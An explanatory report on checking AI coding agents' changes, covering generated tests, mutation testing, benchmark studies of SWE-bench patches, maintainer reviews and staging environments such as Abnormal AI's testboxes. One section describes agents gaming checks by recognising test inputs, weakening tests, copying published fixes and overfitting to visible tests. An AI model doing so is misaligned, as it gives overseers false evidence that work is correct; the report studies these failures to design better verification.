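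The main experiment was easier for ADAPT than everyday use would be. The projects are public, so the developers' own tests may have been in the models' training data. ADAPT also received information about which test files the developers had edited, which wouldn't be available for a pull request without tests. The tool runs each test only once per version, so a flaky test can qualify by chance. A test that passes 90% of the time regardless of the code would fail on the base version and pass on the head version in 9% of checks. The agent often checks several times, which gives such a test more chances to qualify.

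Berndt and colleagues found that generated tests for four database systems were slightly flakier than the existing ones. Of 115 flaky tests they examined, 72 relied on an order that the database doesn't guarantee. When they planted a flaky assertion in an example test, GPT-4o and a 2024 model from Mistral copied it into two-thirds of the new tests for SAP HANA, SAP's commercial database, and half of those for MySQL. Newer models may copy less, but a team that has agents learn from its old tests should still repair the flaky ones first.

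### When the new code serves as the specification

ADAPT has no separate statement of what the change should do. It assumes the new code is correct and writes tests that check whether the code keeps its current behaviour. Haratian and colleagues state that their measure captures "change sensitivity, not PR correctness", and Zhou and colleagues likewise assume that the pull request contains no bug.

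In the payment retry example, suppose the agent does think of the lost reply and starts with the test that allows at most one charge. The test fails on the head version, and the tool prompts the agent to fix the test. The agent rereads `pay`, finds that it charges again after any timeout, and changes the expected number of charges to two. The new test fails on the base version, which charges once, and passes on the head version, so it is a valid fail-to-pass test, but it requires the double charge. If the team merges it, the test will fail when someone corrects the fault.

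Such tests are still useful after someone has confirmed that the change is correct, because they can catch later edits that break it. They can also expose a fault by accident, by running lines that nothing had run before. Zhou and colleagues submitted 12 of ChaCo's tests to open-source projects, whose maintainers had merged 8 by the time of the paper. The tests revealed two previously unknown bugs in SciPy, a scientific library.

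BLAST depends less on the new code because it also reads the issue. The success rate of its language-model part fell from 29.1% to 20.2% when that part was given only the issue's title instead of the full description, which is another reason to link pull requests to their issues. Kitsios and colleagues then ran BLAST on three Mozilla repositories for three months. It proposed a test for 11 of 32 pull requests, and the developers judged 6 of the 11 tests valid.

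### Comparing behaviour with the stated purpose

*Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle* (Pradel, 2025) makes more use of a change's description. Its tool, Testora, prompts a language model to write up to 40 short programs that use the changed functions, runs them on the code before and after the change, and compares the output. It reruns any program whose output differs, to discard flaky differences. Testora then gives a model the pull request's title, description and discussion and has it answer five questions about each remaining difference: whether it is noteworthy, whether randomness could explain it, whether the program used public functions, whether its inputs were legal, and whether the developer intended the result. Testora raises an alarm only if all five answers point to an unintended change.

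In one case, a pull request was described as making a SciPy function accept more types of array. It also changed the function's result for the same ordinary input from 2.3588 to 2.5285. The description gave no reason for the result to change, and the developers had merged the pull request without noticing that it did.

Testora found 19 regressions across four Python projects. Six had already disappeared from the latest code. Pradel reported the other 13, and developers confirmed 10 of them. He had first inspected the alarms by hand, so that rate overstates how accurate the tool's alarms are. On 164 labelled differences, 25 of them unintended, the five questions had a precision of 58% and a recall of 60%, which means about 15 unintended changes found, 10 missed and 11 false alarms. A check took 12.3 minutes on average and cost $0.003 in model fees. Pradel used GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model even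 then, and current models may be more accurate. Testora also skips pull requests that change more than three source files, which would exclude many of the larger changes agents make.

Testora would probably notice that the retry turns an error into a successful order, and would rightly classify this as intended. It would catch the double charge only if one of its programs simulated a lost reply and printed the number of charges. The classifier would then have to recognise two charges as unintended, although the pull request's description says only that fewer purchases will fail. Many models would infer this from general knowledge, but a written requirement would be more reliable.

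### Mutation testing

Mutation testing measures how good the tests themselves are, which the methods above don't measure. A program makes many copies of the code, called mutants, each with one small fault, and runs the tests on every copy. If any test fails on a mutant, that mutant is killed. If they all pass, it survives, and the tests would miss a real fault of the same kind. The mutation score is the number of mutants killed divided by the number made. It rarely reaches 100%, partly because some edits don't change the program's behaviour.

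Suppose the agent has fixed the retry by adding an idempotency key to both calls. One mutant deletes the second call, and the agent's original test kills it because the order no longer goes through. Another mutant removes the key from the second call. It survives the original test, whose fake service never charges on the first attempt, and this shows that no test in the suite checks the key. The lost-reply test kills this mutant, provided its fake service ignores a call that repeats a key, as the real service does. A third mutant makes checkout retry after any error instead of only after a timeout. Both tests still pass, so the team also needs a test with a declined card.

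In *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work at the company in which about half of the tests that found simulated bugs didn't increase coverage, so coverage alone would not have shown their value. Mutation testing measures whether tests catch such bugs, but the traditional objection is that it takes too much computation, because the tests must be run again for each simulated bug, or mutant. Meta reports in *LLMs are the key to mutation testing and better compliance* (2025) that language models have removed the barriers to using it efficiently at scale.

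### Meta's tests that are meant to fail

Mutation testing plants new faults in the code but doesn't reveal faults that are already there, and this gap matters for the retry. Meta has adapted the method to look for such faults in proposed changes. Meta (2026) describes just-in-time tests, which a language model generates for a single change before it reaches production, so nobody has to maintain them afterwards. Meta looks for tests that pass on the base version and fail on the head version, the reverse of what ADAPT looks for.

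Becker and colleagues call such a test a weak catch, and a strong catch if its failure reveals a real bug. In their most successful workflow, a model infers the purpose of the change from the code, title and summary, and lists ways that implementing it could go wrong. For each risk, the model builds a mutant of the base version, writes a test that passes on the base version and fails on the mutant, and runs that test on the actual change. A simpler workflow treats the change itself as the mutant.

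| How the tests came about | Tests | Weak catches | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for later use that happened to fail on the change | 13,001 | 29 | 0.2% |
| Written for the base version, no other condition | 4,499 | 89 | 2.0% |
| Written for the base version, must add coverage | 1,440 | 14 | 0.9% |
| Written for the base version, guided by mutants | 754 | 6 | 0.8% |
| Written with the change treated as a mutant | 1,621 | 41 | 2.5% |
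| Written from the inferred purpose and its risks | 811 | 52 | 6.4% |

Becker and colleagues report that knowing about the change gives four times as many weak catches per test as the approaches in the third and fourth rows. The advantage over the second row is only about twofold. Most weak catches are false alarms, because most changes are supposed to alter behaviour. Sorting the candidates with language models and a set of rules saved about 70% of the human review. Engineers checked the rest and contacted the people responsible for 41 changes. Eight confirmed a bug, and four of those bugs would have caused serious failures. Each false alarm took only a few minutes to dismiss, because in their first message the engineers just described the changed behaviour and asked whether it was expected.

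One confirmed bug for every five messages is a good rate if the failures are serious. But nobody knows how many bugs the workflow missed, and it examined only changes that another model had already rated as risky. It ran overnight on the previous day's submissions.

For the retry, whether the test is useful depends largely on how precisely the model describes the risk. "The customer pays twice" could lead to a mutant that always charges twice. A test of an ordinary purchase would kill that mutant but pass on the faulty retry. "The customer pays twice if the first charge succeeds but its reply is lost" leads to the right test. The sorting rules could still discard that test if it counts calls to `charge`, because they treat a test that expects a certain number of calls to a function as a probable false alarm, usually with good reason. A test that adds up what the customer has paid is more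 likely to reach an engineer, and its message is easy to answer: "After a lost reply, the customer used to pay 40 euros and now pays 80. Is that expected?"

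## How often a change that passes its tests is still wrong

The payment retry passes all of checkout's older tests and the agent's new one, but it still charges some customers twice. Researchers who study this problem call a set of edits a patch, and they call a patch plausible if it passes the available tests. A patch is correct if it does what the people who asked for it need, on every input the program will meet, without breaking anything else. A machine can check plausibility in minutes, but even experienced people disagree about correctness. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches. Each patch received five judgments, which were unanimous for only 118 patches.

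The distinction comes from automated program repair, a field that tried to fix bugs by machine long before language models could write code. An early system, GenProg, made many small edits to a program and kept the versions that passed the tests. As Wu and colleagues recount, other researchers reran its patches in 2015. Some failed the tests they had supposedly passed, and others passed but damaged the program. For two later systems, SPR and Prophet, wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. Novice programmers also wrote patches that fit the tests better than the requirement. Language models make much better guesses than GenProg did, so the old ratios don't apply to them, but agents still use test results to decide when a patch is finished.

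### Stricter tests for patches that had already passed

Most recent measurements use SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task consists of an issue and the repository as it was before a person resolved that issue. The agent writes a patch without seeing the tests from the human pull request, and the patch counts as a solution if it passes them. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that engineers screened for fairness.

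Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, re-examined 877 plausible patches from the agents CodeStory, Learn-by-interact and OpenHands. SWE-bench runs only the test files changed in the human pull request, so they first ran each project's full test suite. They then compared each patch with the human fix using their tool PatchDiff, which prompts a language model to write tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other. PatchDiff runs each test 20 times per patch to discard flaky ones.

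UTBoost, another tool from 2025, adds tests written by a language model to the benchmark. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach and applied it to 11,041 plausible patches by the 30 leading agents at the end of 2025. GPT-5 first wrote tests for the code around the human fix. It then wrote wrong versions of the fix that passed every test so far and added tests to reject them, which is a form of mutation testing.

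| Stricter check | Plausible patches | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All of the project's own tests | 877 | 68 fail (7.8%) |
| PatchDiff's comparison with the human fix | The same 877 | 260 behave differently (29.6%) |
| UTBoost's added tests | 11,041 | 105 fail (1.0%) |
| SWE-ABS's added tests | The same 11,041 | 2,184 fail (19.8%) |

A patch can behave differently and still be correct. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 divergent patches by hand. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. If the 77 are typical, about 11% of all the plausible patches were certainly incorrect.

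The last two rows of the table concern the same patches, yet one rate is twenty times the other. The measured error rate depends mostly on how thoroughly someone checks the patches. It can also be too high if the added tests reject correct patches. Yu and colleagues found that their new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required details of the human fix, and they corrected those tests before counting. Leaving those tasks out lowers the count from 2,184 to 1,683, or 15.2%. The leading agent scored 78.8% on the original tests and 62.2% on the corrected ones, which moved it from first place to fifth.

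Harder tasks don't necessarily have better tests. On 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark covering four programming languages, the same method lowered agents' scores by an average of 16.5 percentage points, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified. Even tests written to catch known errors miss many of them. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes 484 patches that passed their tests, but that two families of models labelled incorrect and that failed when the researchers ran a counterexample. A set of 493 added tests rejected only 264 of these patches.

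The program that runs the tests can be at fault too. Wu and colleagues report that UTBoost's developers found that the benchmark misread test logs, and that correcting this changed the verdict on 79 patches in SWE-bench Verified.

### What maintainers would merge

A project can have good reasons to refuse a patch that passes every test. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) review 296 agent-written pull requests. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. METR did not tell the maintainers which pull requests came from agents.

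The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted counts as 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would not merge about half of the agents' test-passing patches. On average across the five models, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

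The agents had only one attempt and could not respond to comments, so some of the rejected patches might have needed just one more round of revision. However, the maintainers were lenient about missing tests, which they ignored. They also had no CI results and knew only that each patch had passed an automated grader.

The newest model in that study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, several generations behind those in use now. Acceptance rose more slowly than benchmark scores with each new model, but METR considers this trend weak, and it is not statistically significant when the analysis includes only the leading model of each period.

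FrontierCode gives some evidence on newer models. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, describes a benchmark of 150 tasks written by maintainers of 36 open-source projects. The maintainers also wrote the grading criteria and marked some as blockers, meaning they would refuse to merge a solution that failed them. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. On the 100 hardest tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% in June 2026. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 54.6% on version 1.1 of the benchmark, according to LLM Reference's *FrontierCode Main*. The revision of the benchmark may explain part of the rise. Since no solution can score above 100%, Opus 5.5 must have passed every blocker in at least 54.6% of its attempts, so at most 45.4% failed one. This figure isn't comparable with the half in METR's study, because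 it is a share of all attempts on difficult tasks, while METR's is a share of patches that had already passed tests.

### Why they turn a passing patch down

The maintainers in METR's study gave one main reason for each rejection: the patch did not resolve the issue, it broke other code, or its own code was poor. The study had no separate category for misread requests, although these need a different remedy.

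Yu and colleagues read 100 patches that had passed the original tests but failed their new ones. The logic was wrong in 47, and another 35 handled the main case but missed others. One task in Django, a web framework, required code to give a database password to another program, which accepts only text. Twenty-five patches didn't convert the password to text. They passed because the original test used a text password, but they fail if the password is a number.

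Of the 22 patches that Wang and colleagues judged incorrect, 11 damaged neighbouring code. One was CodeStory's patch for a bug in SymPy, where creating a point with a certain option switched off raised an error about imaginary coordinates even when there were none. The patch skipped the check whenever the option was off. This removed the false error, but the patched program also accepts points that do have imaginary coordinates, which it should refuse.

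Poor quality can be a reason to reject code that works. In one FrontierCode task, all warnings had to go through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines directly. The output is identical today, but if someone later sends warnings to a file, only the first line of a long warning will reach it. Agents also edit more than they need to. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) counted 2,717 unneeded edits in 6,724 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified. Of these, 617 could not be removed without making the agent's own tests fail, so those tests were checking code that the task didn't require.

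Some requests are too vague to settle whether a patch is right. Wu and colleagues cite an inspection of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, which found that 10% of the descriptions lacked information needed for a solution, such as a required name. Vague descriptions probably also explain why Wang and colleagues could not decide whether some of their 51 unresolved patches were correct. More testing doesn't help until someone says what the program should do. A judge model may notice that a requirement is missing, but it also makes mistakes. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) found in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* that weaker reviewers rejected more wrong patches, but also more correct ones, when given structured but unchecked evidence.

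### From benchmarks to a company's own code

None of these percentages is a fault rate for company code. SWE-bench tasks are old issues from public Python projects, and the human fixes in METR's sample change about 17 lines on average. Few faults in a mathematics library depend on how another service fails, as the retry fault does, so a company's rate could be higher than the benchmark's.

Other differences would lower the share of passing changes that are wrong. An agent used at work can ask questions and revise its change after review, and a company may have much better tests than the few that came with an old pull request. The 11,041 patches in the SWE-ABS study also all address the same 500 issues, so one weak test can let dozens of wrong patches pass, as in the Django example.

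A company can estimate how often its own merged agent changes are wrong by asking code owners to review a random sample of them again. Mixing in some unlabeled human changes, as METR did, would help the company interpret the result. If the owners would also reject a third of their colleagues' merged work, part of the apparent fault rate reflects disagreement among reviewers.

### Security patches

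The obvious test for a security fix is usually the exploit, an input that triggers the flaw. *PatchIsland* (2026) describes the usual validation as compiling the patched program, replaying the exploit and running the existing tests. A patch can pass all of these checks by removing the function that crashed. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) points out that a patch can also block only the route the exploit took and leave the flaw reachable by another.

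In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) collected 112 historical bugs from 84 projects in C, C++, Go and Rust. Besides the exploit test and the older tests, each patch had to pass the tests that the original developers wrote for their own fix. One bug made PHP's `range()` function crash when given a mixture of a number and a list. An agent could stop the crash by refusing all mixed inputs, and that patch would pass the exploit test and all the older tests. It would fail the developers' test, which checks that PHP accepts a number together with numeric text such as `'0'`.

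In the controlled experiments, which used Claude Sonnet 4.0, telling the agent how to build and test a project raised the success rate against exploits by about 20% for C and C++ programs, but did not bring the patches closer to what the developers wanted. Le and colleagues report that pass rates on the developers' tests remain low across models and are only marginally higher in newer ones. Newer models are better at stopping the crash, which the agent can usually test for itself.

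Another way to check a security patch is to attack it again. In *P2Patch* (2026), a program searched for new exploits against patches that had already passed validation, using 101 published vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java software. The program got past the patch in 41% of runs. Feeding each new exploit back into the repair raised the share of attacks blocked in an independent test from 78.1% to 84.7%.

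In *SecProbe* (2026), experts judged 8 of 100 test-passing patches incomplete, a much lower figure. But they reviewed only patches on which two ratings by GPT-5.6-Luna differed widely, so they would have missed any fault that both ratings overlooked. Neither figure is an overall error rate, because the 41% counts successful attacks and the 8% counts incomplete patches among those whose ratings differed widely.

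### Correct changes that fail

A test can also reject a correct change, because a test written alongside one solution may require details that other correct solutions lack. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 177 correct patches in which 45 differed from the developers' own, some by changing a different place in the code.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 82 tasks (59.4%), about one in six of the whole benchmark. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, the tests for a task from pylint, a Python code checker, import a function called `get_annotation`. The task never mentions that name, so a working solution that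 uses another one fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the description didn't mention. One SymPy task describes a single bug, but its tests come from a pull request that fixed three.

OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It withdrew that recommendation after auditing SWE-Bench Pro. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a researcher judged 200 of the 731 tasks broken after agents investigated them, and a panel of engineers found 249 broken. Some tests were too strict, while between 4.1% and 9.4% of tasks had tests so thin that an incomplete solution could pass.

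METR found far fewer wrong rejections than OpenAI did. Maintainers in METR's study reviewed 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed the SWE-bench tests. They found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one issue. METR's sample was tiny and not random, and OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests are most likely. The true rate is probably between the two groups' figures.

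Wrongly rejecting a change in a pipeline wastes time and can make the code worse, because an agent may rework a good change to satisfy a bad test. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment that kept only the fixes that passed generated tests. Of those, 47.8% were correct by the benchmark's standard, but the filter discarded four-fifths of all the fixes that met that standard.

FrontierCode tries to avoid the problem by having a language model adapt names and other surface details in a test to the solution before the test runs. Each task's author must also write a second valid solution in a different style, and the grading has to change if it rejects that solution. The same precaution would help with the payment retry. One valid fix sends an idempotency key with both charges. Another checks with the payment service whether the first charge succeeded and sends a second only if it didn't. A test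 that checks for the key on a second call would reject the other fix, but a test that adds up what the customer has paid accepts both.

### Passing the check without doing the task

Agents sometimes pass a check without doing the task. They may write code that recognises the test's input, weaken the test itself, or look up the answer. Le and colleagues saw agents search the web for an issue's number and copy the published fix. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* says that this version of the benchmark gives zero to runs that consulted such sources. A model may also pass because it remembers the answer. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its reviewers had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter's name from Django's later release notes.

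An agent can also pass its own check without any trick and still be wrong. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined 893 runs of Qwen3.6-27B at the point when a test chosen by the agent passed for the first time. In about half of the runs, the agent had picked the file or module that contained the benchmark's hidden tests, and 28% of those patches still failed the hidden tests. When the agent had run other tests from the repository, 40% of the patches failed the hidden tests.

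Repeated attempts against the same visible tests add to the problem. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment on 449 tasks in which agents could see one set of generated tests while the researchers hid another. The models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, are old, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the model.

| | Passed the visible tests | Of these, failed the withheld tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, first version | 229 | 50 (21.8%) |
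| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after revision | 251 | 64 (25.5%) |
| GPT-4o, first version | 176 | 58 (33.0%) |
| GPT-4o, after revision | 198 | 71 (35.9%) |

Revision produced 8 more correct patches for Claude and 9 more for GPT-4o. But each model gained 22 patches that passed the visible tests, so more than half of the apparent progress was false. An agent that revises until the tests pass will eventually find code that passes, whether or not it is correct. A test the agent has never seen gives better evidence because it played no part in that search. This advantage fades if the pipeline returns the hidden test's full output after every failure, because the agent can start fitting its code to that test as well.

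Keeping tests out of the agent's reach helps prevent a change from influencing its own test results. In the GenProg experiments on PHP, the patched interpreter was used to evaluate its own tests, so a patch could affect whether it passed. A pipeline can avoid this by taking the tests from a protected copy, running them outside the agent's workspace and showing any edits to test files separately to whoever approves the change. Hidden tests shouldn't require a function name that appears only in a file the agent isn't allowed to read.

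For the payment retry, the shop could keep the lost-reply test in a repository that the coding agent can't read or edit. When the test fails, the pipeline would report to the agent only that a lost reply led to a double charge, which is enough for the agent to find the fault.

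## Running the changed service in a staging environment

The retry's tests call `pay` directly and replace the payment service with a few lines of Python. A staging environment runs the whole checkout service with realistic settings, a database and neighbouring services reached over a network. This can reveal faults that no test of a single function would, such as a missing setting that stops the service from starting, or a query for a column that the database doesn't have yet.

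Teams build staging environments in three ways: they share one system, start a complete copy for every change, or share a base system and replace only the service that changed. These designs differ in cost, waiting time and fidelity, which is how closely the environment behaves like production.

### One system, or a copy for every change

Bala (2026), in *Every Pull Request Gets Its Own Environment*, describes a single shared staging environment at a company called Nirvana. It mirrors production, and every change goes there after merging, behind a flag. Testers therefore can't try a feature in a realistic environment until it is in the main code, and a change that affects two services can't be run anywhere before the merge.

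Uber (2024) found that when developers put unmerged changes on a shared staging system, one bad change could break it for everyone else. Sharing worked only where a few teams could coordinate their releases by hand. Testing changes one at a time would be too slow for the security company Abnormal AI, whose agents open more than 200 pull requests a day. According to the company's *Make Every PR Prove Itself*, deploying one service through the full release process can take 20 to 30 minutes. At that speed, a single system could take only 48 to 72 changes in 24 hours, even with no time for testing.

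If each change gets its own full copy of the service, nobody has to wait for a shared one. These copies take few resources when the product is a single application. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI product in which the coding agent starts a separate instance for each change and operates it through a browser. The agent can search that instance's own logs and measurements to check a requirement such as a startup time below 800 milliseconds. The instance and its data last only until the task ends.

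Copies of a system get harder to run as the number of services grows. Lyft used to give developers a private environment called Onebox. These environments became slow and hard to start because each service could depend on others many levels deep, and the monitoring tools couldn't keep up with all of them (InfoQ, 2022). Some teams at Uber had the same problem when they tried to start every relevant service on one machine.

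Nirvana chose full copies anyway. It has about 26 services, and two techniques keep the cost down. CI builds only the services that changed and takes the others, already built, from staging. The database is a copy-on-write clone, which at first shares all its stored pages with the original. The storage system copies a page only when one side writes to it, so the time to create a clone doesn't depend on the size of the database. An environment is ready in about 15 minutes, costs a few dollars in computing over its lifetime, and is deleted when the pull request closes or a time limit runs out.

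At three dollars each, 200 copies would cost $600 a day, perhaps as much as one engineer. Anthropic reached 17,000 changes a day on ordinary weekdays in September, and a copy for each change at that level would cost $51,000 a day. Each copy would cost far more in a system with hundreds of services.

### Replacing only the changed service

In the shared-base design, a test of checkout starts one service instead of 26. The 2025 article *Testing Microservices Without Cloning the World* explains how this works at SeatGeek, a ticket seller. When a service needs another service, it first looks for that service's address in the change's own environment. If the address isn't there, the lookup falls back to the stable staging system.

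Uber uses its production environment as the base for testing. The new version runs in a sandbox that receives no customer traffic. Test requests carry a label that routes them to the sandbox for one step, and they otherwise pass through the same services as customers' requests. They act on behalf of test users, and their data go either to a separate store or into the production database with a label attached. The surrounding services are about as realistic as they can be, but keeping test and customer activity separate depends on every service handling the labels correctly.

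Uber runs each test a second time, in parallel, against the newest main code, to separate faults in the change from faults that were already in the main code. It retries failed tests to deal with random failures. A test that passes 90% of the time fails three attempts in a row only once in a thousand, but Uber's largest service has 300 tests, so at least one would still fail by chance in 26% of runs. Uber therefore got those 300 tests to pass 95% of the time. It also stops a test from blocking merges once its pass rate on the main code drops below 90%, except for tests of core functions and legal compliance.

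Incidents per thousand changes at Uber fell by 71% in 2023. The company had no comparison group, so other improvements that year may account for part of the fall. The sandboxes also test changes to settings, which cause up to 30% of Uber's incidents. A pipeline that checks only code would miss these changes.

Nirvana first tried a shared base but abandoned it. Each request had to carry a header naming its environment, and every service had to pass the header on. This works for direct calls, but almost half of Nirvana's deployments include a worker that takes jobs from a shared queue. By the time the worker picks up a job, the original request has ended and its header is gone. A staging worker could therefore run a job that belonged to a pull request and write the result to the wrong database without any error. Scheduled jobs and calls from outside companies never had the header.

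SeatGeek also found that redirecting web requests was not enough, because some of its services communicate through a message queue. Uber placed a proxy in front of its message system to forward test messages to the right sandbox. Bala preferred isolation that doesn't have to be repeatedly verified, although Nirvana has yet to build the separate queues and file storage it plans for each copy.

| Design | Cost | Waiting time | Fidelity | Typical failure |
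|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared system | One system, however many changes | Changes queue for a turn | High for merged code, poor when several unfinished changes run together | One bad change blocks everyone |
| Full copy per change | Grows with the number of services and of changes | About 15 minutes for Nirvana's 26 services | High, with data as recent as the clone | Too slow or expensive as services multiply |
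| Shared base, one service replaced | One base, plus one service and its data per change | About two minutes at Abnormal AI | High, if every connection goes where it should | A request or job silently reaches the wrong copy |

None of the private copies runs under production's load. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) studied an agent that could read all the code, run the application and test it against a local database. The agent couldn't reproduce the incidents because they appeared only with production's data and simultaneous requests.

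### Abnormal AI's testboxes

Abnormal AI's staging environments, called testboxes, each run the changed service in a configuration close to production's, with private data stores, and use a shared base for everything else. In July 2026, agents in 64 engineering teams used more than 3,000 testboxes in 30 days. At 200 pull requests per working day, the agents would have opened about 4,400 in that time, so many pull requests had no testbox, even if none used more than one. Some changes presumably needed only the lighter checks.

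The work begins with a test plan, which an agent writes into the specification and which appears on the pull request before there is any code. The plan sorts the checks by where they can run:

- **Devbox checks** run on a developer's machine or in an equivalent cloud sandbox.
- **Testbox checks** need live infrastructure. For a changed API, the interface through which other programs call a service, the agent sends a real request and also tries one that the service should refuse. For a web page, it takes screenshots with and without data. For a service that processes messages, it supplies representative messages and checks the effects.
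- **Manual checks** require human judgment. Each one needs a short note explaining why the other two kinds won't do, and a check that consists of running a command doesn't belong here.

A plan written before the code can't copy the code's mistakes, but generated tests can if they use the new code as their specification. The plan can still repeat a misreading of the request.

Abnormal AI's services already used aliases for their databases and neighbouring services, which a configuration layer translates into addresses. The testbox redirects the connections by changing this translation, leaving the service's code alone. If a change involves several services, the agent lists them in a short file called a manifest. Those services connect to one another, and connections to anything not listed fall back to the shared test resources.

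The private data stores run the same database software as the deployed service, in the same version, each in its own container. What goes into them depends on the store:

| Store | Contents in a testbox |
|---|---|
| Postgres (a relational database) and OpenSearch (a search engine) | A clone of the data in the deployed test system |
| Kafka (a message stream) and DynamoDB (a database of records looked up by key) | Synthetic records made from a template |
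| File storage | A separate folder-like prefix in the real storage area for each run |

Abnormal AI doesn't copy message streams because it doesn't want captured messages stored in a sandbox. The clones also come from a test system, so how realistic they are depends on how closely that system's data resemble production data. For example, a shop's test database might contain no orders from before the last change of currency, so testing wouldn't reveal a fault that affects only those orders.

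An agent controls a testbox with four tools:

1. `testbox_cluster_apply` reads the manifest, creates the services and data stores, and fills the stores.
2. `testbox_start_service` launches the code from the pull request.
3. `testbox_service_status` returns one of four states: ready, pending, crashed or completed.
4. `testbox_exec_in_pod` runs a command inside the environment, such as a request to the service, a database query or a new message in a stream.

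The agent reads the result, corrects the code and tries again in the same testbox. It can do this during the task, before anyone has looked at the code. An engineer can also start a run by writing `/testbox` in a comment on a pull request.

Over about 250 runs, the median time until all services in a testbox had started was 112 seconds. The mean was just under three minutes, so some starts took much longer. A normal deployment takes 20 to 30 minutes, but that includes the rest of the release process, so comparing the two overstates the testbox's speed advantage. The difference still matters for an agent that needs five attempts, because it would wait about two hours for normal deployments but would need to set up a testbox only once.

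### Four seeded rows

One of Abnormal AI's examples is a small change to an API that lists which detection rules matched a message. The agent had to make the API return two more fields from the database, the time the rule engine evaluated the message and the latency (the delay between sending and evaluation). The returned values had to match the stored ones exactly, the latency had to be right even when it was zero, and pagination (splitting a long list into pages) had to keep working.

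The agent started the service from its branch with a real Postgres database and seeded four rows, which means that it inserted records whose contents it knew. Then it called the API with a small page size. The times below are invented, but they show how four rows can test all three requirements:

| Row | Sent | Evaluated | Expected latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10:00:00.000 | 10:00:00.000 | 0 ms |
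| B | 10:00:01.000 | 10:00:01.250 | 250 ms |
| C | 10:00:02.000 | 10:00:05.000 | 3,000 ms |
| D | 23:59:59.900 | 00:00:00.100 the next day | 200 ms |

Row A would expose code that treats zero as a missing value and omits the field. Row D would expose code that subtracts the clock times and ignores the date. With two rows to a page, the first request should return A and B and the second C and D, so a mistake at the boundary would show up as a repeated B or a missing C. The agent can write down every correct answer before it makes the first call. With cloned data, it would first have to check whether any row has a latency of zero.

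In the real run every value matched, and each row came back exactly once. This is better evidence than a unit test with a mock database, because a real database applies its own rules for storing and rounding times. But four rows can't show whether the query is still fast on a table with millions of rows, or what the API returns for old messages that have no evaluation time. The agent also picked the rows itself, just as it picked the fake payment service in the retry's test. The requirement about zero latency helped because it took one of those choices away from the agent.

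### A blank page and two wrong connections

Early on, a testbox loaded a page with the right title and the status code 200, meaning success, but the page's program never drew anything. The harness uploaded a screenshot of the empty page as evidence, and the pull request got a green comment. Every automatic signal was positive, so only a person who opened the screenshot would have noticed the problem.

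Abnormal AI's screenshot tool now calculates what fraction of the pixels differ from the most common colour and returns a preview of the page's text. A blank page scores close to zero and has no text. The pixel count wouldn't catch a page that shows an error message or another customer's data, because that page isn't blank. To catch those problems, a person or an automated check has to compare the text with what the change should display.

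The second failure was harder to see because connecting to the wrong database produced no error. Redirection works only if all code that looks up an address uses the changed aliases. Abnormal AI shipped two components that ignored them and connected to a database other than the testbox's own.

Such a mistake can let a bad change pass its tests. Suppose checkout's testbox has a private payments table, but the component that records charges still writes to the shared one. If the changed code charges a customer twice, both charges go to the shared table, and a test that checks the private table for double charges passes. The stray rows may also confuse the next team that uses the shared table.

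A program on each machine now records which systems a testbox contacted, so that Abnormal AI can compare them with the manifest. This comparison can detect a wrong connection only after it has been made, and by then the service may have written data. A firewall rule that blocks every address outside the manifest and its permitted fallbacks would prevent the connection, but more runs would fail when somebody forgets to list a dependency. Another simple check is to put a unique marker in the private database and have the service read it back before the tests begin.

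Abnormal AI adds a check to its testboxes and its planning instructions whenever a fault gets past them and causes an incident or a failed deployment. It has published no figures on how many bad changes the testboxes catch or miss.

### Agents that damaged production from staging

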